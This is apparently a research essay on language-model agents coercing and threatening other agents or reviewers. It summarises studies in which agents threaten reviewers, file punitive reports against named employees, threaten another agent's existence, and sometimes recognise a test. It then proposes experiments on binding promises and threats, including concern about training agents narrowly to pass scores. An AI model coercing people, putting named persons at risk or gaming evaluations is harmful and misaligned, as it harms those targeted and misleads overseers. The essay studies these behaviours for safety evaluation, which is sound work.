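*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language-model agent can get what it wants from another through persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of its five settings, an agent tries to get a reviewer to approve something the reviewer should reject: a software feature that breaks data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered plan without disclosing it. In the fourth, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. The fifth, in which two agents do research side by side, tested only persuasion.

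For the coercion runs, Smith and colleagues ordered the first agent to do whatever it took to win approval and to use coercive threats, but forbade it to invent facts or change the proposal. They also gave it extra tools, such as one for reporting the reviewer for delays and one for filing a complaint about a named employee with human resources. They didn't tell the agent that these tools gave it leverage, so it had to work that out, for instance by looking up the project's deadlines. The reviewer received an alert whenever the agent filed a report.

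The table covers the three review settings, with 1,800 runs for each model in the role of the coercing agent.

| Model | Made a threat | Used a punitive tool | Used a tool that put a named person at risk | Won approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 94% | 64% | 18% |
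| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 65% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 98% | 91% | 12% |

Another language model identified the threats, and human annotators agreed with it 82% of the time. The two Claude models used punitive tools only in the code review, almost always to log the unfinished review as blocking the release. Smith and colleagues consider this routine and at most ambiguously coercive. Sonnet refused to coerce in up to 95% of its runs and Opus in up to 26%. Because every agent was ordered to threaten, the table mainly shows which models obey such an order and gives little evidence about which would threaten on their own initiative.

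Ordering an agent to coerce raised approvals by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for an order to persuade and 31.2 for an order to deceive. Coercion raised approvals by 13.9 points in the code review and 8.6 in the research review, but had no detectable effect in the data-protection review. Part of the increase may come from persistence, because a coercive agent could keep pressing after a rejection, whereas a comparison run ended with the reviewer's first decision.

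The threats themselves may not have contributed much. Opus almost never made threats, yet it won approval as often as Kimi, which almost always made them. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved a proposal after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents' arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have let them yield to the threat without appearing to.

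Coercion had a larger effect on the meetings. Each assistant's preferred hour clashed with something important in the other's calendar, but one other hour suited both. Without coercion, nearly all pairs settled on an hour acceptable to the first assistant. When the first assistant was told to apply pressure and never give up its preferred hour, it got that hour in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended with no meeting. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. The coercion runs allowed eight messages instead of twelve, so some of the failed negotiations might have succeeded with a higher limit.

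The order never to give up the preferred hour worked like a commitment that the other side couldn't check, unlike the bet that Schelling's house buyer showed the seller. This may be one reason so many negotiations failed.

### Threats without orders

In another set of experiments from 2026, a model had no instruction to coerce. It played an office worker who needed an agent called Atlas to do a small task, such as writing up meeting notes. Atlas politely refused every time. The model could keep asking, report that the task had failed, or falsely claim that Atlas had done it. It also rated the pressure in each of its messages on a nine-step scale, with threats to Atlas's existence at the top.

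Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Two Claude models did so in one of 60 conversations in a later repeat of the experiment. Giving models authority over Atlas made threats more common. When the researchers hid the scale and had a judge model rate the messages instead, the models from the other four developers made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as Atlas's peer and in 166 of 240 as its manager. An explicit instruction not to coerce brought the number to zero for every model.

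These results come closer to measuring propensity, since nobody told the models to apply pressure. But the researchers designed the situation to elicit coercion by having Atlas refuse whatever the model said, so the rates don't show how often models would make threats in ordinary work.

No threat in either set of experiments was binding. The models that threatened Atlas had no means of shutting it down. Smith and colleagues' agents had working tools, so an agent could file one report and credibly threaten a second. But nothing obliged it to file the second report if the reviewer held out, or prevented it from filing one after the reviewer gave in. Filing a report also seems to have had no downside for the agent, so unlike A in the worked threat against B, it didn't need binding to make its threats believable.

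Models also make promises and threats when they can only talk. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. A player did best by attacking a peaceful partner, but both did better under peace than under mutual attack. Of 80 games without communication, 65% ended in an attack. When the players could post non-binding public messages, the share fell to 42.5%. The models used these messages to announce their intentions, propose informal rules and recall past cooperation. Sometimes they also used them to assert dominance or justify striking first. Since talk alone made this much difference, an experiment on binding needs a comparison group that can talk but can't bind itself.

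### Telling a threat from a promise

Such an experiment also needs a way to classify the agents' commitments as promises or threats. Researchers can compare what the counterpart gets if it refuses with what it would have got if the agent had never approached it. The commitment is a threat if refusing leaves the counterpart worse off, and otherwise a promise, though perhaps one on poor terms. This comparison is a better guide than the commitment's wording, because an agent can phrase a threat politely.

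| Commitment | Counterpart never approached | Counterpart refuses | Counterpart accepts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals exchange bonded lists | 1 | 1 | 3 | Promise |
| First hospital cheats 60% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Promise, on hard terms |
| A harms B unless B pays 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | Threat |

Under this rule, most of the take-it-or-leave-it offers that Wyse and colleagues recorded would count as hard bargains, because a weaker player who refused was no worse off than before the negotiation. The rule doesn't measure fairness, but an observer can assess that by comparing how much each side gains by accepting.

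The comparison has to start before the agent's first move. A might threaten B and also offer a bond as assurance against a second demand. The bond by itself is a promise, since B could turn it down and be no worse off than before the offer. But it is part of a package with the threat, and B gets −3 if it refuses the package, compared with 1 if A had stayed away. The rule also measures only the effect on the counterpart, so a price-fixing pact between two suppliers counts as a pair of promises.

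The messages to Atlas could be threats or warnings. If the model would arrange the shutdown itself, telling Atlas to do the work or be shut down is a threat, because refusing leaves Atlas worse off than if the model had said nothing. But in the scenario, the company would decommission Atlas for failing to do the task. If the company would do this whether or not the model wrote to Atlas, the message is a warning, because refusing leaves Atlas no worse off than silence would. Ozerov raised this possibility in an online forum comment on the results, and pointed out that the model might even be trying to help Atlas survive. He was also interested in giving the model a tool that could wipe Atlas, which would show how often it followed through.

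To apply the rule to this case, the observer needs to know more than the message, including who controls the shutdown and what would have happened without the message. In an experiment, the designer can set both.

### An experiment with three kinds of partner

Suppose researchers let an agent choose between making a promise that a program enforces, making a threat that a program carries out, and not binding itself. The agent would face three kinds of partner, with payoffs like those in the hospital game.

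The first partner is wary and exchanges honest lists only with an agent that has bound itself to be honest, so the agent gets 3 with a promise and 1 without.

The second partner has already bound itself to send an honest list, whatever the agent does. The agent gets 3 if it replies honestly, 5 if it cheats, and 3.5 if it binds itself to be honest, which includes a bonus of 0.5 for binding. Without the bonus, an honest agent would have no reason to bind itself. This setup reproduces the situation in which an offer to bind was most informative.

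The agent can harm the third partner, with the same payoffs as when A could harm B in the worked threat. It can also make a binding promise to trade, which gives each of them a payoff of 2.

| Partner | No binding | Promise | Threat | Selfish agent's best choice | Cooperative agent's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wary | 1 | 3 | 1 | Promise | Promise |
| Already bound | 3 if honest, 5 if it cheats | 3.5 | No gain | No binding | Promise |
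| Can be harmed | 1 | 2 | 3 | Threat | Promise |

The agent has something to threaten with only when it faces the third partner. An agent that chooses a threat against either of the others has probably misunderstood the game, so those choices also serve as a check of whether the agent understands it.

The researchers should use simple programs as partners, because language models respond erratically to threats. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. An agent paired with one of these models might learn that threats never work, or that they work without binding. A scripted partner could be programmed to give in only when refusing would trigger the harm automatically.

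The description of the second partner also needs care. *GT-HarmBench* includes wording that would suit this condition, in which the other party has signed a binding legal agreement, with significant penalties, to take a certain action. Another version adds that honouring the promise is a matter of integrity, which might prompt the agent to behave better.

The researchers would then remove the binding devices and have the same agents meet the same partners again. In this unbound control, agents can still send messages. The main measure is how often an agent is honest with the partner that can't retaliate, when the agent would get 5 instead of 3 by cheating. Another is how often the agent threatens or harms the third partner.

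To measure whether agents keep their word, the researchers could borrow a method from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026). That study assigned public announcements to the models instead of letting them choose, so every model had the same opportunities to break its word. Otherwise an agent that promised little would look more reliable than one that promised a lot.

Testing a single bonus of 0.5 would sort agents only roughly. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition should let us compare systems, for example by the incentive at which a behaviour becomes likely. Varying the bonus would allow this comparison. A purely selfish agent should bind itself to honesty only once the bonus exceeds 2, because only then is 3 plus the bonus more than 5. An agent that would never have cheated should accept any bonus that outweighs the effort of binding. An agent that switches at 1.2 would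 fall between the two.

A separate test would measure whether an agent can write a commitment that does what the agent intends. The researchers would state a goal, such as paying a supplier only for gloves that arrive on time and pass inspection, and have the agent draft the contract. They would run the contract on cases the agent hadn't seen and count how often it produced the intended result. They would vary the difficulty, for instance by adding conditions, and keep the incentives fixed. The draft should take the same form as in the main experiment, since a model that writes a clear agreement in English may write a faulty one in code.

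Testing the same skill for threats is harder because some models refuse to write them, and a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Voudouris and colleagues suggest studying dangerous capabilities through harmless tasks with the same structure. Writing a penalty clause for late delivery is one such task. Like a threat, the clause has to specify a demand, detect whether the other side has met it, and automatically impose a loss if they haven't.

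### What each view predicts

If self-binding reveals a cooperative disposition, agents that choose a promise with the already-bound partner should also stay honest in the unbound control and make few threats against the partner they can harm. On the strongest version of this view, agents that make promises to the wary partner should behave the same way, but that is unlikely because selfish agents also have good reason to make those promises.

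If binding is a neutral ability, agents that write good promises should also write good threats, and drafting skill should not predict honesty in the control. Among agents that threaten the third partner, the better drafters should extract more. If skilled drafters were reliably gentler, that would count against this view.

If binding makes disposition irrelevant, partners should do about equally well with every competent agent once the devices are available, even if those agents behave very differently without them. This prediction is most likely to hold with the wary partner. The third partner is a harder test. If agents that exploit others in the control choose threats with the third partner, while honest ones choose promises, disposition still matters to the partner even when the devices are available.

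These patterns can occur together. An agent's skill could be unrelated to its honesty, even if its choices with the already-bound partner were good evidence of that honesty. A marketplace of wary partners could work well either way.

### How far the results should move an observer

An observer can turn the results into a probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all agents are cooperative, as judged by the unbound control. The following rates are invented for illustration.

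With the wary partner, 90% of cooperative agents and 86% of uncooperative ones accept a binding promise. The probability that an agent that accepts is cooperative is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.86) ≈ 51%.

With the already-bound partner, 80% of cooperative agents and 20% of uncooperative ones accept. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 80%.

The observer started at 50%, so the first acceptance barely raises the probability that the agent is cooperative, while the second raises it a great deal. Cooperative agents commonly accept in both cases, but other agents accept more often in the first. A refusal would lower the probability to about 42% in the first case and to 20% in the second.

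The difference also affects how large the experiment must be. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need roughly 1,000 agents of each kind to tell 90% from 86%, but about a dozen of each to tell 80% from 20%. These have to be different agents, because running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but doesn't show whether binding and honesty go together across agents. Researchers could get more variety by giving models different training or standing instructions, though the results would then apply to that mixture of agents.

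### What could spoil the test

The instructions could determine the result. An order to maximise points would make a cooperative model look selfish, and a prompt about fairness would do the reverse. Leaving the goal out doesn't fully solve this, because just calling a model a manager made threats against Atlas more common. Researchers could run every condition with a plain job description, then with a selfish goal, and then with a cooperative one. Avoiding threats under all three would be stronger evidence of cooperativeness than avoiding them only when the wording encouraged it. The results would still describe the model together with its instructions, but a counterpart also deals with that combination in practice.

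An agent that plays badly can look either kinder or crueller than it is. With the already-bound partner, a selfish agent might take the 0.5 bonus because it failed to notice that cheating would earn it 5. The test would then wrongly count it as cooperative, which is the false reassurance that the Cooperative AI Foundation warns about. A test could also mistake reflexive punishment for an attempt to extract something. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models playing a public goods game could pay to punish other players. They tended to punish the wrong ones, and some targeted the most conspicuous contributor from the first round.

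Researchers can check for such errors by asking each agent, in a separate session, which option would earn the most and what the contract would do if someone broke it. The second question is necessary because Shi and colleagues found that some models treat an announcement as binding while others do not. But dropping every agent that answers wrongly would change the mix of agents under study. Smith and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they counted only the runs in which an agent tried coercion and followed its other instructions. The estimated effect on approvals rose from 5.7 to 15 points, and a further analysis suggested that the higher figure overstated the effect of coercion. It is safer to report results for all agents alongside those for the agents that passed.

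Agents may also notice that they are in a test. Smith and colleagues didn't control for this, and point out that a model that notices might behave more safely because of its training, or less safely because it realises that nothing real is at stake. In the Atlas experiments, DeepSeek's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 10 of 30 conversations, which tended to reach the most severe threats. Changing the role from manager to peer cut that number to 4, but the threats stayed near their maximum. Agents would easily recognise a menu offering "promise, threat or neither" as a test, so researchers could hide the choice inside ordinary purchasing work, presenting the bonus as a discount on platform fees and the threat as one of several contract templates.

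Finally, developers can train agents to do well on a published score. Suppose a developer trains its agents to accept the promise whenever a partner is already bound, without changing how they behave elsewhere. If uncooperative agents now accept 80% of the time, as cooperative ones do, an observer who sees an agent accept should still put the probability that it is cooperative at 50%. If training raises the uncooperative agents' rate only to 70%, that probability rises to about 53%. Training that made agents honest in every situation, including those without binding, would not be a problem, because the agents would then be cooperative.

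Researchers could make narrow training harder by keeping some scenarios secret and changing the payoffs and the kind of work between rounds. They would also have to repeat the unbound control in settings the developer hadn't seen, since a developer could train for a familiar control too. They should record what agents do as well as what they say. The Claude models almost never threatened reviewers in words, but they logged reviews as release blockers. If that was coercive, a score based only on wording would miss it.

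Even an accurate score may not apply to later agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the tendencies of current models to come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes, such as winning negotiations, could behave quite differently, so each would need its own test.
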